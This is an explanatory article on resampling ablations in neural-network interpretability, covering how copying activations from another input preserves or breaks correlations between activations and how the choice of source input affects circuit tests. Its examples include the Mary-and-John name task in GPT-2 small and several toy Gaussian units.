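# Resampling ablations and the correlations between activations they keep or break

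## What is a resampling ablation, and what are joint activation statistics?

A resampling ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces an internal component's value with the value that component computes on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, usually use this method to test a claim about which parts of a network produce some behaviour. Joint activation statistics are the patterns in how several internal values vary together across inputs, such as which values rise together and which combinations are common or never occur. A resampling ablation disturbs some of these patterns because it combines values from two different runs.

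### The network as a graph

An activation is the value, usually a vector (a list of numbers), that a component of a network computes on a given input. Most work on resampling concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The residual stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it through attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small two-layer networks), which transform the information at a single position.

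Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a plain sum. At layer $\ell$ it is the embedding $e$ plus everything that earlier components have written, and the heads within a layer work independently of each other:

$$r_\ell = e + \sum_{\text{earlier heads}} h + \sum_{\text{earlier MLPs}} m$$

Each component takes this sum as input, after a rescaling step, so any component's output can reach every later component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses the standard representation of these connections, a computational graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges show which outputs feed into which computations. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges claimed to be responsible for a given behaviour.

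The standard worked example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each, continues it with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 heads that produces most of this behaviour. Some heads early in the circuit (duplicate token heads and induction heads) detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" more than "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The paper measures the behaviour by logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

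### Ablate, then measure

A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and researchers commonly test it by interfering with the network. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts from the nonprofit AI-safety laboratory Redwood Research, calls this "ablate, then measure". The experimenter removes the parts that should matter under the hypothesis and checks that performance drops, or removes the parts that should not matter and checks that performance holds up. Because removing any large piece of a network is likely to reduce performance, Li and Subramani also remove a random set of components of the same size and make-up and compare the damage.

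Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads outside their circuit and found that the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Such a result helps show which components matter, but it gives much less evidence about what information each of them handles. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out this limit of ablations in general in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

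To disable a head, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its output. The output is one term in a sum, so leaving it out is the same as replacing it with zero.

Call the prompt about Mary and John the base input, meaning the input on which the experimenter is testing the behaviour. A source input is another real input from whose run the experimenter copies an activation, for instance "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Write $Z(x)$ for the activation on base input $x$, $x'$ for a source input, and $P$ for the dataset from which inputs come. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, list four options for the replacement value $\tilde z$:

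- Zero ablation writes $\tilde z = 0$.
- Mean ablation writes the activation's average over the dataset, $\tilde z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[Z(x)]$.
- Noise ablation writes the value the activation takes when random noise corrupts the base input, $\tilde z = Z(x + \epsilon)$.
- Resampling ablation writes the value the activation takes on a source input drawn from the dataset, $\tilde z = Z(x')$ with $x' \sim P$.

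We can split a head's output into a constant part and a part that depends on the input, $Z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation, which deletes both parts, with mean ablation, which keeps $\mu$ and deletes $\delta(x)$. Resampling keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$. On the example prompt, a name mover head contributes nothing under zero ablation. Under mean ablation it contributes something like "a name goes here", with no specific name, and under resampling it contributes "Alice".

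Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once on the result. Resampling ablation runs the network separately on each copied activation, and experimenters normally repeat this over many sources and average the effects. The two are easy to confuse because both involve averaging, but they can give very different results in a nonlinear network. Resampling is also noisier. McGrath and colleagues took replacement values from 15 alternative prompts and still found that the effect varied a great deal from one source to the next.

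### Why copy from another input?

Redwood Research bases its argument for resampling on what people mean when they call a component unimportant. They mean that its activations "aren't encoding any information that's relevant to this subtask", though the behaviour may well depend on the activations' general character, such as their typical size and spread. Nobody means that the network makes no use of the activations at all. The right test of that claim would be to replace them with huge numbers or NaN ("not a number"), which would wreck almost any network.

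Resampling translates that claim almost directly into an experiment. The copied value $Z(x')$ follows the same distribution as the original $Z(x)$, but it carries no information about the base input $x$, because the experimenter drew $x'$ independently of $x$. Under the hypothesis that some early head is irrelevant to the choice between "Mary" and "John", copying in its output from the sentence about Alice and Tom should leave "Mary" as far ahead as before.

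On this view, zero and mean ablations test something different, because they replace the network with a slightly different one that has a part deleted. The appendix to the *Causal scrubbing* posts describes three ways this goes wrong.

One problem with mean ablation is that the component may never produce the mean value. Suppose a simplified activation equals $+1$ when the repeated name came second in the opening clause (as "John" does in the example) and $-1$ when it came first. If both orders are equally common, the mean is 0, but no sentence in the dataset gives 0. Wang and colleagues had a related concern about zero ablation. They considered zero an arbitrary value, noted that later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in offset, and found zero ablation noisy in practice. They therefore used means, which they computed over sentences with three unrelated names, separately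 for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

Mean ablation can also raise or lower performance arbitrarily, because training never constrained what the network does at a value that never occurs. The appendix gives the example of a network that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when one irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the network's predictions are already too high, and improves the score on data where they are too low.

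The last objection to zero and mean ablation is that they remove variation. The appendix describes a hypothetical network with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Normally the output depends on M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, a backup module, M3, replaces it. Zero or mean ablation of M2 has the same effect as dropout, so M3 replaces M2, performance barely changes, and M2 appears to have been unused. A resampled M2 is still active but carries the wrong information, so performance falls and the experimenter learns that M2 mattered.

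This last example is somewhat unrealistic, according to the appendix, but something like it does happen. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspected that dropout during training was the cause. But McGrath and colleagues used resampling ablations and found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In the middle layers, later components restored roughly 70% of what the ablation had removed. So although resampling removes the cue in the toy example (a silent module), the network can still compensate, which can make a component look less important than it is.

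### Does the choice matter in practice?

The choice of replacement values can change the result of an ablation a great deal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by ablating all the other edges, which made up 71 to 95% of the total. In models with 410 million parameters or more, setting those edges to zero pushed accuracy below 0.4%, while mean ablation left these models with 14 to 68% accuracy on the inputs from which the circuits came. With resampled replacement values, circuits did slightly better on their own kind of input than on others, but this advantage vanished under zero ablation and lost statistical significance under mean ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations, not to any real specialisation of the circuits.

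In other experiments the choice hardly matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how far they act as backups for others, reports a stable ranking under zeros, means, resampled values and random values with matching mean and spread. Li and Subramani ablated with zeros, repeated the work with means and reached the same conclusions. And Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, could zero every component at one position except a chosen eight, and the model still produced the same token, which eight random components never managed in 115 predictions. (The other positions were intact, so this is a milder operation than it sounds.)

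Zero ablation can also be a reasonable choice. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it because the versions of mean ablation feasible in its setting often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, and it interprets a large effect only as evidence that the network needs the heads when they are removed completely. That seems fair, since zeroing a head tests what happens when it disappears. Testing whether the head's information matters requires a replacement that changes that information and as little else as possible, and resampling is the best candidate.

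McGrath and colleagues call resampling "probably the most principled" option because every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations. Resampling is therefore more likely to preserve odd features of real activations, such as the few extremely large values that appear in big language models, which replacing activations with zeros would remove. An experimenter can also hold properties of the input fixed by choosing which dataset the source inputs come from.

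### Two activations at once

All of this is true of the copied activation. The rest of the network, however, is still processing the base input.

The marginal distribution of an activation describes how it varies on its own over the dataset, while the joint distribution of several activations describes how they vary together, including their correlations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as many features, most of them zero on any given token. The "marginal" ablation rule in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces each feature's value with a random draw from that feature's own past values, including zeros, so it can switch on a feature that was zero on that token. A gentler rule in the same paper resamples only the positive values and leaves the zeros unchanged.

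The prompt about Mary and John gives a small picture of the difference. According to Wang and colleagues, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both attend according to where the repeated name first occurred, and both supply that position to the S-inhibition heads. Reduce each to a single number, $A$ for a duplicate token head and $B$ for an induction head, equal to $+1$ if the repeated name came second in the opening clause and $-1$ if it came first. Real activations are long vectors and real heads are not this tidy, but the arithmetic carries over. Now leave $B$ as the base input sets it, and resample $A$ from a random source:

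| $A$ | $B$ | Share of ordinary runs | Share of runs with $A$ resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 0 | 1/4 |

Each marginal distribution is the same in both columns, with $A$ and $B$ each equal to $+1$ half the time. The joint distribution is different. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ has dropped from 1 to 0, and half of the resampled runs contain a pair of values that no sentence in the dataset produces.

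A later head reads the residual stream, where the contributions add up. If the two heads write their signals in the same direction and with equal strength, the S-inhibition heads ordinarily receive $+2$ or $-2$, but in half of the resampled runs they receive 0. The appendix's objection to mean ablation was that it produces this kind of in-between value, and training constrained the network's response to it no better here. Resampling avoids the problem in each individual activation but creates it in the inputs of the next component.

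This happens beyond the example because of how the source is chosen. The experimenter draws it without regard to the base input, to break the link between the activation and that input. But every activation left on the base run is a function of the base input, so this also breaks the copied activation's link to all of them. A single resampled activation may therefore be on-distribution, meaning of a kind the network produces on ordinary inputs, while the combined inputs to one node or the network's whole state may not be.

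Redwood's *Causal scrubbing* appendix says that the inputs to a test should have "some of the correlations that they usually do", but expresses uncertainty about which ones matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that work of this kind often assumes, without testing, that the altered states are realistic for the network. Values that are each natural on their own may form an unnatural combination, and a test score may reflect that combination as much as the missing information. Which correlations survive depends on how the experimenter copies the values.

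## Which correlations survive when activations are copied from another input?

A resampling ablation divides a network's activations into a replaced set $S$ and a retained set $R$. For now, $R$ contains only activations that do not depend on $S$, such as those in earlier layers or in other heads of the same layer. On an ordinary run, a single input $x$ determines both sets, and over the dataset they follow a joint distribution $P(S,R)$.

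### One source for the whole set

In the plainest scheme the experimenter draws a single source input $x'$, independently of the base input $x$, and copies every member of $S$ from its run. The network then holds $S(x')$ next to $R(x)$. Over many draws, the patched state follows

$$P_{\text{patched}}(S,R) = P(S)\,P(R)$$

All the values in $S$ come from one real run, so they vary together exactly as they normally do, and so do the values in $R$. Every link between a member of $S$ and a member of $R$ disappears. In the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of activations varies together, the two off-diagonal blocks become zero:

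$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_{SS} & \Sigma_{SR}\\ \Sigma_{RS} & \Sigma_{RR}\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_{SS} & 0\\ 0 & \Sigma_{RR}\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros slightly understate the loss, because independence also removes relationships that a correlation cannot detect. (If one activation is symmetric around zero and another is its square, their correlation is already zero, but resampling one of them still separates them.)

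Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "total ablation" for any replacement that is statistically independent of the base input, which includes resampling, mean and zero ablation. They also point out that the values of internal components are often deterministically related, so total ablation breaks many links between them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, and no two give the same $S$ or the same $R$. Ordinary runs then produce 1,000 combinations of $S$ and $R$, while resampling can produce a million, of which 99.9% are new. However, many of the new combinations may differ from natural ones only in ways that don't affect later components.

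In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 base inputs with each of 1,000 source inputs, and in each pair the source supplied all the replacement values outside the circuit. In one task, a small transformer predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Seven of the ten worst results shared the same source, a function with a parameter called "file", and the patched network favoured "file" even though the base input did not contain it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit play a strong role in this task. The correlations inside $S$ probably contributed to the error, because the replacement values all carried information from the same function and could together support the same wrong answer.

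Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing. A replacement value deletes information about the base input, but it may also insert information about another input. The network may then process $x$ as if it were $x'$, as seems to have happened with "file". Or the inserted information may conflict with information in the retained components, because the links between $S$ and $R$ are broken, and the network may respond in a way it never did to any training input.

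Replacing more components can break fewer links. When all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small take their activations from one source, no two heads come from different runs, although the embeddings still come from the base input. Replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task leaves 118 heads on the base run, so $26 \times 118 = 3{,}068$ pairs of heads come from different runs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tried both in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with sources that contained three unrelated names. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing the 26 lowered it by about 4.7. The number of mismatched pairs can't explain this alone, because it also matters which heads are replaced. But the result shows that the damage from replacing a set of heads is not the sum of the damage from replacing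 each one.

### A separate source for each component

The experimenter can also draw a fresh source for each member of $S$. If the members are $S_1, \dots, S_k$, the patched state follows

$$P_{\text{patched}}(S,R) = P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(S_i)$$

Now the correlations inside $S$ go too, and each replaced component keeps only its own marginal distribution. We can measure the total change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It splits into two terms, where $H$ is entropy (the amount of variation in a quantity, measured in bits) and $I(S;R)$ is mutual information (how much $S$ reveals about $R$):

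$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S,R)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{patched}}\big) = I(S;R) + \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(S_i) - H(S)\Big]$$

Copying all of $S$ from one input removes only the mutual information $I(S;R)$. Copying each member of $S$ from a different input also removes the bracketed term, which is zero only if the members were already independent.

A small example shows how much a broken correlation can matter. Let $A$ and $B$ be two activations that are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation 0.8. A later unit fires when $|A-B|$ exceeds 2, so it responds to a mismatch between them. On natural inputs

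$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = 1 + 1 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$$

The threshold of 2 is therefore 3.16 standard deviations from the mean, and the unit fires on about 0.16% of inputs. If the experimenter copies $A$ from an independent source, the marginal distributions of $A$ and $B$ stay the same, but the variance of the difference rises to 2. The threshold is then 1.41 standard deviations from the mean, and the unit fires on about 15.7% of inputs, roughly a hundred times as often.

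| What the experimenter does | Correlation of $A$ and $B$ | How often the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.16% |
| Copies $A$ and $B$ from one source | 0.8 | 0.16% |
| Copies only $A$ | 0 | 15.7% |
| Copies $A$ and $B$ from two separate sources | 0 | 15.7% |
| Sets $A$ to its mean | undefined ($A$ is constant) | 4.6% |
| Sets $A$ and $B$ to their means | undefined (both are constant) | 0% |

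Breaking a correlation can also make a unit fire less often. A unit that fires when $|A+B|$ exceeds 2 responds to $A$ and $B$ being large in the same direction, so breaking their correlation lowers its firing rate from about 29% to 15.7%.

Mean ablation, in the last two rows, leaves no variation to correlate. It also moves the activation less than resampling does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a 2026 study of an image-recognition network, puts the difference at a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, because a resampled value differs from the original by the gap between two samples, while the mean differs from it by one sample's deviation. Resampling did significantly more damage than the paper's standard ablation in seven of the network's 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

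Shared and separate sources, by contrast, move the activations equally far on average, but their effects differ when a later component adds the replaced values together. If ten heads each write a signal with variance 1 in the same direction, and every pair has correlation 0.8, a shared source gives their sum a variance of $10 + 90(0.8) = 82$. Ten separate sources give a variance of only 10, because the signals partly cancel. A shared source can therefore push the network strongly towards the source's answer, as in the "file" case, where separate sources would have a weaker and less consistent effect.

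There is little evidence on how much the choice matters in a trained model. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, included both schemes in a check on Pythia-410M, a small language model. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, in different proportions, and they measured how much the proportion shifts the model's preference between two answer words. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from prompts with the opposite proportion, under eight combinations of ablation and replacement rules. The lowest scores for reproducing the shift, where 1 is an exact match, ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 across four ways of ordering the symbols.

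In three of those orderings, however, all the prompts with a given proportion are identical, so separate sources supply exactly the same values as a shared one. Only the random ordering can reveal a difference between the two schemes, and the lowest score there was 0.68. That score limits how much harm separate sources could have done in this experiment, but it does not isolate their effect from that of the other rules.

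### Heads, positions and features

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as one component. Activations copied together as a single block keep their correlations with one another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* lists whole layers, attention heads and individual neurons as common choices of component. It treats replacing a neuron as replacing one direction in a larger activation space.

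In GPT-2 small, a head's output before its final projection is a vector of 64 numbers. Copying the whole vector from one source preserves the correlations among them, while drawing each number from a separate source breaks those correlations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* makes a similar comparison. Its resampling rule copies a head's whole vector, while its Gaussian rule generates each number at random from that number's own mean and spread. In the paper's test of ablating heads one at a time to find backup heads, resampling scored 0.691 and Gaussian replacement 0.699, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The gap is well within the reported variation between prompt seeds, so the correlations inside a head made no visible difference to this ranking, though a score this coarse could hide changes for particular heads.

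The correlations that survive also depend on token position. If the experimenter replaces a head's output only at the last token, its outputs at all other tokens belong to $R$, and the replacement breaks their correlations with the new value. Replacing the head's outputs at every position with those from one source input keeps these correlations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pools activations from every position of 96 prompts and draws one vector from the pool, so a head at the last token can receive a value that it computed at the first token of another sentence. This preserves the marginal distribution pooled across positions, but not the distribution specific to the last token.

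Pooling draws over positions is a serious change for some activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% once the first position is left out. A pooled draw would occasionally put one of those first-position outliers in the middle of a sentence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first position, so position does not always explain the concentration.

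The same paper gives a case where correlations between individual features matter. Its sparse autoencoders often rebuild the dominant direction from several dozen features that each point only partly in that direction. The parts that point elsewhere can cancel one another. In four models, the experimenters took 50 of the most important features and removed only the part of each feature's contribution outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature, which is consistent with the damage coming from disrupted cancellation. They set contributions to zero rather than resampling them, but a value drawn separately for one feature would generally disrupt the cancellation too, even if that value were typical for the feature.

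### Everything downstream is recomputed

Components that depend on $S$ belong neither to the replaced set nor to $R$ as defined above. Call them $D$. The network computes them afresh from a mixture of two runs:

$$D = f\big(S(x'),\,R(x)\big)$$

The formula $P(S)P(R)$ does not directly describe $D$, and even the marginal distribution of a downstream activation can shift. In the example, the downstream unit is unpatched, but its firing rate rises from 0.16% to 15.7% because its inputs no longer vary together. Any component that reads from this unit then receives an input whose marginal distribution has changed, so the disturbance can spread through later layers.

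The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found is a change of this kind. When they resampled the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the model's original answer. The other attention layers hardly changed in their examples, while many later MLPs had a weaker effect. The paper calls these first examples largely anecdotal. The disturbance can therefore be quite local, even though every later layer receives the mixed input.

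How much of the network falls into $D$ depends on where the experimenter intervenes. In transformers like these, activations at one position never depend on later positions. Replacing a head's output at the last token therefore leaves activations at all earlier positions at their base values, while replacing it near the start of the sentence can affect later layers at almost every position. To keep a downstream component at its base value, the experimenter has to fix it explicitly, as path patching does along chosen paths.

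Some mixing is unavoidable in a transformer. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream carries information around every component, and other heads in the same layer provide further routes. They call all these routes the component's bypass. Write $Y(b,m)$ for the output when the bypass carries values from input $b$ and the component carries its value from input $m$. They define the interaction between the two as

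$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(x,x) - Y(x',x) - Y(x,x') + Y(x',x')$$

This is zero if the component and its bypass have additive effects, as they do when everything downstream is affine (a linear function plus a constant). In the example, the difference $A-B$ is linear, so its average stays at 0 however the experimenter draws $A$ and $B$. Breaking the correlation changes the unit's average firing rate only because of the threshold. A broken correlation does not change the average output of an affine computation, but it can change the output's variance.

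Real networks have many nonlinear steps, but some artificial benchmark networks have very little interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs compiled into transformers with a tool called Tracr. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and pair of inputs tested. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a mismatch between two variables often has no effect. Good results on such programs are therefore a weak test of whether a resampling method can handle broken correlations.

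### Why not draw every activation separately?

The appendix to Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* posts considers a hypothesis under which four activations are unimportant. Two feed into one later node, and the other two feed into another. The experimenter could copy all four from one source input, use one source input for each pair, or use a separate one for each activation. Redwood considers all three options reasonable and says they test subtly different hypotheses. Drawing the values more separately makes the hypothesis more specific, because it has to permit more swaps.

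"Every activation" has no fixed meaning, because a network can be rewritten as a different graph that computes the same output on every input but may have different nodes. Redwood treats such rewrites as legitimate and uses them routinely. An experimenter can merge several nodes into one, duplicate a node whose output goes to several places, or split an activation into the part along some direction and the remainder. Each rewrite changes which activations get separate sources. For example, if the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small are 12 nodes, each head gets its own source, but if the whole attention layer is one node, all 12 heads share a source.

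The example with $A$ and $B$ shows how large the difference can be. Rewrite the two activations as their sum and their difference:

$$U = A + B, \qquad V = A - B$$

The later unit now fires when $|V|$ exceeds 2, the same condition as before, and $A$ and $B$ are easy to recover from $U$ and $V$. The covariance of $U$ and $V$ is $\operatorname{Var}(A) - \operatorname{Var}(B) = 0$. Since they are jointly normal, they are independent on ordinary inputs, so drawing them from separate sources leaves their joint distribution unchanged. $A$ and $B$ therefore keep their correlation of 0.8, and the unit fires on 0.16% of inputs, compared with 15.7% when every node in the original graph was drawn separately.

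A rewrite can even change the marginal distribution of an activation. Suppose $A$ is replaced by two nodes that each carry $A/2$, and the network adds them. Ordinary runs are unaffected, but if the experimenter draws the two halves from separate sources, their sum has variance $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$ instead of 1. With a hundred equal parts, the variance falls to $1/100$, which makes resampling ablation nearly the same as setting $A$ to its mean (mean ablation).

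Nobody would choose that division in practice, but the choice between neurons, heads and features raises the same issue and has no obviously right answer. By default, Redwood Research's algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant inputs to a given node, though experimenters can rewrite the graph to group them differently. Redwood chose this default because it wants to keep some of the usual correlations, and because it expects that an experimenter who started by drawing everything separately would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together to avoid a very high loss.

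## How much depends on which other input the activations come from?

The formulas above assume that the experimenter draws the source input without looking at the base input. Many experimenters choose the source with the base in view, and this changes which correlations survive. Three choices are common. For the base input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they look like this:

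- A random source is any other sentence from the task data, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to".
- A counterfactual source is the base input with one minimal edit, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".
- A feature-matched source is a random draw from the inputs that share a stated feature with the base. If the feature is that the repeated name came second in the opening clause, the sentence about Alice and Tom qualifies, but it would not qualify if it ended in "Alice gave a book to".

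### What a shared feature preserves

Let $F$ be the feature on which source and base agree. Among the inputs with a given value of $F$, the experimenter still draws the source independently. The replaced activations $S$ and the retained activations $R$ therefore follow the earlier product rule within each value of $F$:

$$P_{\text{patched}}(S,R) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(S \mid f)\,P(R \mid f)$$

For any two activations $A$ in $S$ and $B$ in $R$, a standard identity (the law of total covariance) splits their covariance into two parts:

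$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid F],\,\mathbb{E}[B \mid F]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,B \mid F)\big]$$

The first term is the correlation that comes through $F$, and the second is the correlation that remains among inputs with the same $F$. Taking the activations from a random input with the same $F$ keeps the first term exactly and sets the second to zero, while taking them from a fully random input removes both.

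The pair of activations with correlation 0.8 from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose they have this form:

$$A = F + u, \qquad B = F + v$$

Here $F$ has variance 0.8, and $u$ and $v$ are independent of $F$ and of each other, with variance 0.2 each. Both activations have variance 1, and their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(F) = 0.8$. A random source replaces $A$ with $F' + u'$, which shares nothing with $B$, so the correlation falls to 0. A source matched on $F$ replaces $A$ with $F + u'$, and then

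$$\operatorname{Cov}(F + u',\, F + v) = \operatorname{Var}(F) = 0.8$$

$A$ and $B$ keep their full correlation, because only $F$ connected them. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the later unit that fires when $|A-B|$ exceeds 2 also keeps its natural rate of 0.16%.

Matching on $F$ works this well only because $F$ explains all of the correlation. Suppose instead that $F$ has variance 0.5 and that a second shared feature $G$, which the experimenter has not thought of, has variance 0.3. $A$ and $B$ still have correlation 0.8 on ordinary inputs, but matching on $F$ now keeps a correlation of only 0.5, and the unit fires on about 4.6% of inputs. Coarse matching has a similar effect. In the original example, matching only on the sign of $F$ keeps a correlation of about 0.51.

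The base input and the edit together completely determine a counterfactual source. Everything the edit leaves alone stays the same, including incidental details such as $u$ that a feature-matched draw would change. But the correlation through the edited feature may change sign rather than disappear. If the edit reverses the sign of $F$, the patched value is $-F + u$, and its correlation with $B$ is $-0.8$.

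| Source for $A$ | Correlation of $A$ and $B$ | Mean squared change in $A$ | How often the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary run) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16% |
| Random | 0 | 2.0 | 15.7% |
| Matched on $F$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16% |
| Counterfactual, with $F$ reversed | −0.8 | 3.2 | 29% |

The same thing happens in the simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, where a duplicate token head and an induction head both signal which name is repeated. The two signals disagree in half of the patched runs when sources are random, and in all of them with the counterfactual source above, because the edit always changes which name is repeated. This makes the test more sensitive, since the source never carries the same signal as the base. But it also means that every run contains a pair of values that no sentence in the dataset produces.

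### The cost of matching

The swap leaves unchanged whatever the source and the base share, so the experiment doesn't test it. In the example, matching on $F$ reduces the mean squared change in $A$ from 2.0 to 0.4. If later components use $A$ only to read $F$, the matched swap will do almost no damage, which shows that $u$ is unimportant but not that $A$ is.

A feature-matched source can test whether anything other than the feature matters at a component, while a counterfactual source that changes the feature can test whether the feature itself matters there. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran both kinds of test on the same activations. Their prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an invented label, such as "foo" for every compliment and "bar" for every complaint. The last sentence has no label, and the model has to supply it. They measure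 performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other.

In an experiment on the language model Qwen3-4B-Base, researchers replaced one of the six example sentences in a prompt with a sentence of the opposite class and left its label unchanged. The margin fell by 2.87 nats. They then ran the original prompt, copying in only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the altered prompt. (Keys are the vectors that attention heads use to decide which positions to read from.) This lowered the margin by 2.35 nats, so most of the effect passed through those keys.

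When the replacement sentence had the same class and length as the original, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and none of the sets of activations copied from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06 nats. Together, the two results suggest that the label tokens pass on the class of the preceding sentence and very little else that affects the answer. The counterfactual sentence alone could not have shown that they pass on little else, because it differed from the original in both wording and class. Neither test covers what all three prompts shared, such as the other five examples and the last sentence.

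Causal scrubbing applies feature matching recursively, from the output back to the inputs.

### Symmetric token replacement

Researchers were already using counterfactual sources before anyone had carefully compared them with the alternatives. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key words for related ones with the same number of tokens, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The other method keeps the words but adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

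Their experiments reversed the direction of a typical ablation. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, copied in one activation from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original answer ("Paris") came back. The corrupted prompt was therefore the base input, the source of everything outside the patched component.

The two methods gave different results about which parts of the model mattered. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Restoring the layers around layer 16 had by far the largest effect with noise, but this peak was barely visible with token replacement. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On the Mary-and-John task, they counted a head as detected if its effect was at least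 two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, token replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate token heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head. Every detected head belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but both methods missed much of that circuit.

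Zhang and Nanda preferred token replacement because, in their experiments, its corrupted prompts follow the same distribution as fresh prompts from the task, so the model should process them with its usual mechanisms. They suspected that noise breaks these mechanisms and offered some evidence, which they called tentative. One early head normally helps with the Mary-and-John task by attending from the second "John" back to the first. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared, and the head appeared to hurt performance, which it never did under token replacement.

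They did not claim that the results from noise were illusory, and on some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Their argument is a convincing reason to prefer real prompts to noisy ones, but it applies only to the two unpatched runs. The patched run still combines activations from two prompts, and with a symmetric edit those prompts differ in exactly the feature under study.

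### Matching on whether a feature is active

The effect of matching can be very large in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the clearest numbers, from a comparison of three rules for resampling one feature of a sparse autoencoder at a time. Two of them appeared earlier: the marginal rule, which draws from all of a feature's past values, and the gentler rule that leaves zeros alone, which the paper calls support-preserving. The position-stratified rule also leaves zeros alone, but it draws the positive values from similar token positions, such as positions 8 to 15. (For features with too few positive values in that range, it draws from all positions.)

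The support-preserving rule is a form of feature matching. The autoencoder feature is either active in both source and base or inactive in both, and the position-stratified rule also matches their approximate position.

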